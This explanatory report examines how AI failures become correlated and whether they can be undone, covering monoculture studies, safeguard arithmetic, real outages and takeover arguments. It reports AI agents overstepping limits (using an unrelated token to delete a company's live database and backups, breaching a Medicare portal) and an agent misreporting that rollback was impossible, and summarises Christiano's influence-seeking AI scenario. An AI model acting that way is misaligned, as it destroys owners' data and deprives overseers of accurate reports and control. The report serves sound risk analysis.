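*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the damage depends on how many agents receive the corrupted information. In the experiment, teams of agents answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia documents. The researchers used three Qwen models and six team layouts, and ran each question with and without corrupted information. When only one agent received the corrupted information, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received it,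 accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In the worst case the researchers highlight, the accuracy of a team with a mesh layout fell from 38% to 8%.

This makes sense because an agent with good information can correct or outvote one with bad information, but no agent can do so when they all have the same bad information. Even teams running the largest Qwen model, which was the most accurate in every layout before the corruption, lost 21 to 33 points. All the agents in a team ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing models would have reduced the losses.

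These experiments suggest that agents pass an error on when they have no other information to rely on, but weaken it when it doesn't arrive as an order and they have separate grounds for rejecting it, such as another source or a calculation they can redo.

Yu and colleagues also tried to trace errors to their source. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the team's connections to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions ranked conditions by severity fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a model that skipped the intermediate agents. In a separate test, they disabled one agent's role and tried to identify it. Picking the agent whose work had changed most was correct 43% of the time, and subtracting the changes inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%. In another test,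 restoring only the agent that the method picked raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of a team working normally. Such tracing could make repairs much faster, but it needs records of what each agent does when everything is working.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared training is another common cause of failure, and it is harder to see than corrupted shared input. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop, where one disease can destroy the whole region's harvest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes monoculture as the tendency of models with the same components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs.

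Someone who applies to ten banks for a loan seems to have ten chances. If all ten use the same model, and it misjudges this applicant, the ten applications are worth about as much as one. No bank has to behave unreasonably for this to happen. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis, as Cohen and colleagues summarise it, a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each organisation separately and still leave everyone worse off than a set of noisier, independent judgments would. (Insurers worry about correlated errors for a similar reason, since they rely on losses not all arriving together.)

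Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all fail on the same case. Each model might have been unlucky in the randomness of its training, in which case retraining with fresh randomness helps. Or the dataset might lack information that any model would need, and then retraining does almost nothing.

For example, suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose finances look unusual but who reliably repay. A random training set of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing nobody from that group. In that case, every model trained on it may reject the whole group, however many models there are. Reducing the chance of this gap to 1% would take about 4,600 applicants. Similarly, adding more votes to the repeated voting that solved the million-step puzzle would not correct an error that all the votes share.

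### How often different models make the same mistake

If models from different companies failed on different inputs, monoculture would matter only to users of the same product. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this using hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often they picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

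| Dataset | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company were somewhat more likely to agree on their errors, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and underlying designs differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. If this pattern holds for newer models, AI systems will make fewer errors as they improve, but a larger share of those errors will be common to all the leading systems.

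The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got no interviews. Some of this gap is legitimate, since good screeners should agree that certain applicants don't fit the job.

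*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated, and concluded that the three models it tested amount to "a single oracle with noise". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

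The way Spiro calculates errors makes this less impressive than it sounds. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error contains the same outcome, which produces a correlation by itself. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and independently give random answers close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the questions resolve as yes, the correlation between their errors is:

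0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.01 is the variance of each person's forecasts. These two forecasters share no information and no bias, yet their errors correlate more strongly than those of any two models in the study. The human figures come from earlier research, so they may not be comparable either. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

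Spiro also checked whether people had begun to copy the models. After ChatGPT's launch, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved no further towards the models' answers than their movement towards the truth would explain. This is mildly reassuring if people are to remain an independent check, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines which differences between models are associated with separate failures. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with ordinary file compression, since two texts built in similar ways compress better together than two built differently. They then subtracted the part of the effect due only to length and character frequency,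 which they estimated by shuffling the texts.

Pairs of models that structured their answers differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors after controlling for structure, so two models can give answers with different meanings to open-ended questions and still make the same mistakes on the benchmarks. The association may be modest partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, were all fairly similar.

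### The common-cause calculation

Even a small amount of shared failure can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss an average of one error in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a fraction c of each checker's misses comes from a cause that makes both miss together, such as a false entry in a database they both consult. If q is the miss rate of one checker, this cause strikes with probability cq. Each checker's other misses have probability (1 − c)q and remain independent, so both happen together with probability ((1 − c)q)². Adding the two gives a very close approximation:

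P(both miss) ≈ cq + ((1 − c)q)²

If a tenth of the misses share a cause:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Together, the two checkers let through about 1 error in 900, eleven times as many as two fully independent checkers would. More than 90% of those errors get through because of the shared cause, even though nine tenths of each checker's misses are still independent.

Adding a third checker hardly helps, because changing the square in the formula to a cube makes the second term even smaller but leaves the first term unchanged.

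| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If two checkers have a 10% overlap, halving it reduces the share of errors that both miss to about 1 in 1,700, which is much better than adding a third checker of the same kind. Replacing one checker with a much worse one can be better still. If the replacement misses 3% of errors but shares no causes of failure with the other checker, both miss only 1 error in 3,300.

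The formula is a simplification, because a real cause may disable only some of the checkers. The value of c is also hard to find. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so their agreement rates aren't estimates of c.

### AI reviewers and layered safeguards

Companies often use one AI model to review another's work. If the reviewer checks an answer by comparing it with its own, it approves every wrong answer that matches. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also underestimated stronger models, because a judge that relies on its own answer marks a correct answer as wrong whenever its own is wrong.

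An AI judge can make a system look more reliable than it is by missing errors that a similar AI reviewer would also miss once the system is in use. A sensible precaution is to test each judge against known correct answers before trusting its error rates. A reviewer that runs the code or checks a figure against the original invoice is less prone to this problem than one that relies on its own opinion.

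*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. Its example is ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

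Most real cases lie between these extremes, but the common-cause formula shows that the middle is closer to the bad end than it might seem. If only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the chance of total failure is:

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.01

The risk is now one in a hundred, a hundred million times the one in ten billion that results from multiplying the ten failure rates together.

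Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI behave safely against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. The cheapest techniques, which train a model on ratings from people, from other AIs or from weaker supervisors, share almost all of their weaknesses. For example, all three can fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Two less common techniques complement each other better. One has AIs debate in front of a human judge, and the other finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, but neither guarantees that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

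These are the researchers' reasoned judgments, not measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the seven conditions involve AIs that deceive or collude, which is a different problem from ordinary unreliability. The arithmetic doesn't depend on those judgments or on deception or collusion, so it applies equally to a payment system whose AI fraud check, AI compliance check and AI auditor all rely on the same customer database.

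### Does mixing providers help?

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. The best evidence for it is a voting test by Tieman and Markou. They chose groups of five models whose answers to the open-ended prompts were built as differently as possible, and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other groups. They gave 72.4 correct answers per 100, compared with 71.6 from the others.

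That is a real gain, but much less than independence would bring. When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups mostly left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on those they answered. An unanswered question can still be much safer than a wrong answer if a person is available to deal with the question.

Mixing different models can reduce accuracy. In a small preliminary test, Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark. Mixed teams under a central coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. The test measured overall success but didn't measure shared errors. Agreement rates on Helm and Hugging Face were only a few points higher for models from the same company, so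 using models from different companies would be expected to lower agreement by only a few points.

Using a different provider also doesn't protect against failures caused by something outside the model. Two companies' products may use the same cloud service or read the same faulty database, and they may even run on the same underlying model. Using several providers can keep a service running when one has an outage, but their models may still make the same mistakes.

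*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether the measurements show monoculture. Any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and the usual baselines ignore that some questions are harder than others.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones. Each model is 80% accurate overall. A baseline that uses only accuracy gives an expected rate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% for both being wrong on the same question, but the actual rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. The models look correlated even though their errors on the hard questions are independent.

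Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

However, Jo and colleagues' second experiment weakens the case for dismissing monoculture. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a question is for AI, so analysts have to infer it from the models' answers. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared among those models as they added other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is strongest, and the researchers say they can't yet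 tell which explanation is right for Helm.

For someone who relies on two AI checkers, the dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk. In the example above, both models are wrong on 8% of questions, whatever the reason. If those questions are hard for every model, switching providers won't help much, and the second check should be a different kind, such as a physical measurement or a person with separate information. If the cause is shared training data, a model trained on different data might be enough. Running both checkers on a set of known errors would show how often both miss an error, but not why. If the true rate were 1 in 900, observing ten joint misses would take about 9,000 known errors.

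## What recorded failures show about damage and repair

When every check misses an error, the outcome depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. Some of the clearest records involve AI coding agents that deleted data, because a missing database is hard to overlook and several owners have published accounts of what happened.

### Agents that deleted data

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a task in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's real data. That volume also held backups, as Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, so the agent deleted those too. The deletion took 9 seconds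 and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

PocketOS's founder at first wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the data was back two days later, "apparently in full". The hosting company, Railway, explained the recovery in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Even so, car rental firms had no access to their bookings for 30 hours.

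PocketOS got its data back because Railway restored it from a copy meant for a different kind of disaster. Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In July 2026 a Railway user complained of a similar loss in denseflux's *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (2026). Railway replied automatically that it could not restore data after user-initiated actions, including those an agent took for the user. Railway also warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

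DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, came close to permanently losing its data in February 2026. Its owner, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that keeps a file listing everything it has built. He had left that file on an old computer, so Claude Code began building duplicates of servers that already existed. While cleaning up the duplicates, the agent loaded the old file, which listed the real system, and ran the command that destroys everything on the list.

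He noticed the deletion almost at once because the site was down. The automatic snapshots had disappeared along with the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. About an hour and a half later, Amazon's support staff confirmed that they could see a snapshot he couldn't, and they restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. In the end, he lost a day of service and took on a support contract that added 10% to his bill. Against the agent's advice, he had put two projects on shared infrastructure to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, which in Perrow's terms tightened the coupling between them.

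Kaya and colleagues point out that in both cases, and in the Replit deletion of July 2025, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. The Replit agent had said a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked, so an agent's account of whether damage is permanent deserves little trust. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a smaller case of the same kind, in which a law professor recovered a year of lecture notes from Dropbox's version history after Claude deleted them during a page-renumbering task.

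One widely repeated case probably didn't involve AI. On 14 October 2026, Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Five days later, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error and a failed backup. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but the original claim came from unnamed sources. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, but the launch slipped from November into 2027.

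### Ways to undo an agent's actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state is easy to undo because a program can cut the most recent text from the agent's context. Changes to the world are harder to reverse, and engineers have four main ways of doing so.

A snapshot is a saved copy of data at one moment. Kaya and colleagues tested 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, on four databases. They recovered every protected row when they had set up the minimum backups that the vendors recommend.

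In one study, researchers had six small AI models do tasks with hidden hazards on nine data systems. With default settings, the models permanently destroyed protected rows in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which automatically saves a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table, but in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, the highest rate. The MySQL figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had purged a log that might have allowed the data to be rebuilt. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the models had destroyed only a spare copy of one table. The models were far weaker than leading agents, so their error rates don't apply to those agents, but the finding about snapshots probably does, because a database restores a dropped table in the same way whichever model dropped it.

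Restoring a snapshot can erase valid changes made after the error. Suppose an agent sets a wrong price at 9:00, customers place 400 orders, and someone notices at noon. Restoring a snapshot taken just before 9:00 corrects the price but deletes the orders. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reproduced this problem with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased that person's edits. Merging the versions kept them when the agent and the person had changed different paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits.

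A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for agents. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files, and its messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. When the task is done, the system checks all the changes and actions together, then either releases or discards them all.

The test used 45 workflows that each broke a policy, for example by passing on a secret found in a log file. Ordinary execution let all 45 through, methods based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. This is a good result for violations that a rule can describe. A wrong price that breaks no rule would presumably pass the check, and the system cannot roll back what it has already sent.

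If an action has already taken effect, a compensating action may offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the classic form, called a saga, in which programmers split a long job into small transactions and pair each with an operation that undoes its side effects. If the fourth step of a travel booking fails, the system cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight.

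The offset is often incomplete. A refund returns the money, but not the flat that someone lost because the deposit arrived late. Some actions have no offset, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as an example. Restarting an agent can add to the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restarted agent may repeat an external action that it should have reversed, for example by making a payment a second time. The same survey coded 435 works on long-running agents, and only 27 of them offered any way to roll back.

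With delayed deletion, the system hides data when someone deletes it and erases it later. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the PocketOS agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay costs little and would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

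Evidence about how these methods work in everyday use is discouraging, though also very skewed. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people relying on an agent system's recovery features during real work:

| Recovery feature | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
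| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Activity logs | 25 | 7 |
| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

Another 54 reports described partial recovery, 45 described failed recovery, and 10 were unclear. One user's undo command removed the user's own uncommitted work along with a bad edit. Another user found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it. Hapuarachchi stresses that these counts are not failure rates. For 98 of the reports, the only evidence from the people involved was GitHub issues, which people rarely open when undo works.

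Logs were the only feature with no outright failures, because a person could use them to work out what had gone wrong and fix it. None of the 38 products offered compensating actions for effects outside the system, although researchers had tested them in three prototypes.

### What has no undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever makes the repair already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

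Disclosed data and sent messages do not meet the last condition. A company can delete a message from its server, but the people who read it still know what it said and may have copied it. Backups can't undo physical acts either, because they restore only records. A pharmacy can restore the correct prescription from last night's backup, but that doesn't undo a wrong dose the patient has already swallowed.

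Many of the tools available to agents can take actions like these. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and found that 333 only read information. They put 115 of the other 203, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them. In 67 of the 73 mismatches, however, Sufi rated the tool as harder to undo than the draft had. The figures also count tools rather than how often agents use them, and an agent might read files far more often than it sends emails.

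Disclosure has the further problem that nothing stops working, so people may find out very late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails released to the Australian parliament:

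| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its email about the breach then sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything, so the damage was probably small. Services Australia could fix the weakness, but it could not undo the agent's reading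 of the files.

A delay this long would also defeat many backups. Railway, for example, offers monthly backups, made every 30 days and kept for three months. Suppose an agent quietly altered records and staff noticed 84 days later. The oldest copy would then be 60 to 90 days old, so the chance that any copy predated the error would be only about one in five (6/30). Restoring that copy would also discard the legitimate changes made during those 84 days.

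### When removing the fault doesn't end the outage

Ordinary software faults caused the best-documented failures of large automated systems. These failures are still relevant to AI because AI products run on the same infrastructure and companies update them the same way, by sending one change to many machines. The operators' post-mortems of three recent outages show that removing the original fault took less time than the rest of the recovery.

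| Outage | Operator removed the original fault after | Service returned after |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | about 10 days, for 99% of machines |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | about 2.5 hours | about 14 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 hours | just under 6 hours |

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its software. The file called for 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

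Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. The others crashed again whenever they restarted, and many could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. The speed of repair depended largely on how many people could work on the machines in person. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and repairing the computers could not restore the days passengers had lost. CrowdStrike had tested the software behind the file but had not released the file in stages. A staged release would probably have confined the crash to a small group of customers.

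Amazon's outage spread from DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services need. DynamoDB relies on automated programs to keep its internet address up to date. One of these programs was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB without an address. The automation could not correct this, so engineers fixed it by hand.

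By then the failure had spread to the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, which had lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, this system tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they experimented, slowing the incoming work and restarting parts of the system. Most of the outage therefore came after they had fixed its cause. Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it worked on a fix.

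Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a failure more closely related to AI. It uses a machine-learning model to detect whether a visitor is a person or a bot, and the model reads a file listing the features it uses. A change to database permissions put duplicate entries in that file and roughly doubled its size. Cloudflare's network copied the file to machines all over the world, and the program that loaded it crashed because the list exceeded a fixed limit of 200 features.

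A good part of the web stopped because other software depended on the program that ran the model, not because the model had classified anyone wrongly. Diagnosis was slow because the database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the updates and restored an earlier version of the file.

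Operators can also respond to a shared fault by taking the system out of use. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept serving city streets. Pausing everywhere made sense because cars running the same software are likely to misread the same situation. It also stopped the danger without anyone having to find the fault first. But Waymo could pause only because passengers had other ways to travel. A hospital that had replaced manual dispensing with an automated system could not pause so easily.

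### Repair tools that depend on the failed system

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how a failure can disable the means of repairing it. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole network. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook designed its address servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, to withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection is faulty. This is sensible when one location has a problem, but that day every location lost contact, so all the servers withdrew and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

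Engineers normally fix such problems remotely, but both the main network and the separate emergency network were down, and many of their internal tools needed the address servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Even then they could not switch everything on at once, because a sudden jump in demand could have damaged electrical systems and caused new crashes. The company had rehearsed large outages, and credited those drills for a smooth restart, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire network. It defended the strict security, arguing that daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be the right decision for Facebook, but its users had no part in deciding how recoverable the service would be.

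Milder versions of the problem appeared in the later outages. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings and route around the failure, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. Amazon's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then blocked legitimate customers from using it.

Adding AI to repair work could create more of these loops. An agent that diagnoses server failures can't help if it runs on the failed servers, or if it reaches its model through a network that has gone down. A company can find these loops in advance by listing everything a repair needs, including passwords, communications and staff access, and checking whether each would work during the outage. The owner of DataTalks.Club now runs a similar check on data every night, rebuilding the database from a backup and confirming that it can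 be read.

### Who did the repairing

Operators repaired nearly all of these failures, at least in the sense of getting services and data back. This is evidence against the view that large automated failures tend to become permanent, but operators had plenty of spare capacity when they made these repairs. Support engineers found snapshots that customers couldn't see, technicians restarted crashed computers by hand, and film editors cut a season twice. If companies keep fewer such people as they automate, or the people lose practice, the same faults will take longer to fix.

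The record is selective too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events involving AI agents and separates those that harmed someone from those in which researchers only demonstrated a danger. This avoids counting demonstrations as harm, but the registry can include only events that somebody disclosed. A company may be more willing to disclose a failure if it recovered its data than if it lost everything. GitHub issues, by contrast, are biased toward failures that ended in loss. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the share of recorded failures that ended in recovery is a poor estimate of the true share.

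People can study only the failures that civilization survived, because a failure that ended civilization would leave nobody to study it. This would be true whether unrecoverable failures were nearly impossible or fairly likely.

Each of these failures also happened while almost everything else was working. During the CrowdStrike outage, more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were unaffected, and the technicians who fixed the rest had electricity, telephones and a way to get to work.

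## Whether a compounded failure could become permanent

A compounded failure would become permanent only if it were so widespread that repair crews lacked even electricity and telephones, and never got them back. Paul Christiano, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and a group that includes Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas have argued that AI could cause a permanent loss. They disagree about how, and most of their arguments depend on more than AI systems making mistakes.

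### Christiano's point of no recovery

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow failure, society gets better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and those goals drift away from what people want, such as less crime. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to steer, and they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

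The sudden failure starts with AI systems that seek influence, which Christiano argues training could produce by accident. Performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so developers would struggle to tell these systems from ones that simply do their jobs. People would give them more and more work, and repair the damage when one failed. Eventually, Christiano writes, society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then have more to gain from holding influence after a collapse than from cooperating, so society's inability to recover would help cause the failure.

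Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failures put other systems in unfamiliar conditions too, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. This part of the scenario is an ordinary cascade that could happen just as easily with systems that have no aims beyond their jobs. Christiano also warns that if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may get no clear warning before the large one.

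Christiano argues that the loss would outlast the cascade because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. He sees this as the key difference from a normal accident. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he imagined society delegating its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said people could not reverse this because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them. Only the first reason applies to systems that are merely unreliable, since a crashed fraud filter, for example, doesn't stop anyone from replacing it.

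Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. In the comments under his essay, Carl Shulman argued that a half-lost state would be unstable, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to fix the rest. The same reasoning favours recovery from unreliable AI, provided the systems people use for repairs don't share the fault.

### Kasirzadeh on worn-down resilience

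*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions spread through connected systems and grow through feedback. Near a threshold, even a modest shock can trigger the collapse.

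Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't cooperate because each has its own crisis. AI errors that used to be minor become serious in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

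In Kasirzadeh's scenario, no AI system seeks influence, but people with bad intentions do much of the damage. Unreliable AI worsens the collapse but doesn't start it. Her general hypothesis is broader, and she mentions that a bug in one AI model might set off failures in the systems that depend on it. A collapse without attackers is therefore consistent with her view, but she doesn't describe one in detail.

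She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it does little to show that the damage would last. Most schools and workplaces reopened within a few years, and vaccines were distributed through the same connections that had spread the virus.

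It is also unclear whether small damages add up. People often strengthen a system after it fails, as when Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay after an agent wiped PocketOS's data. Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it and learn from it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward, and she leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine. Researchers could test her view by tracking how long similar outages last. If recovery took longer every year, that would be evidence for it.

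### Losing influence without any accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to permanent failure that needs no triggering event. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems no longer depend on people to do it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

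The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Past tyrannies needed soldiers and workers, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, making the loss of human influence effectively irreversible.

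In the gradual disempowerment account, every AI system can do exactly what its owner asked. The argument is stronger the more reliable AI is, because an AI system that keeps making mistakes is a poor replacement for a worker. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an alternative route to permanent loss and adds little to the case that accidents could be permanent. It does contribute one useful mechanism, called anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the human skills needed as a fallback can start to shrink years before the automation arrives.

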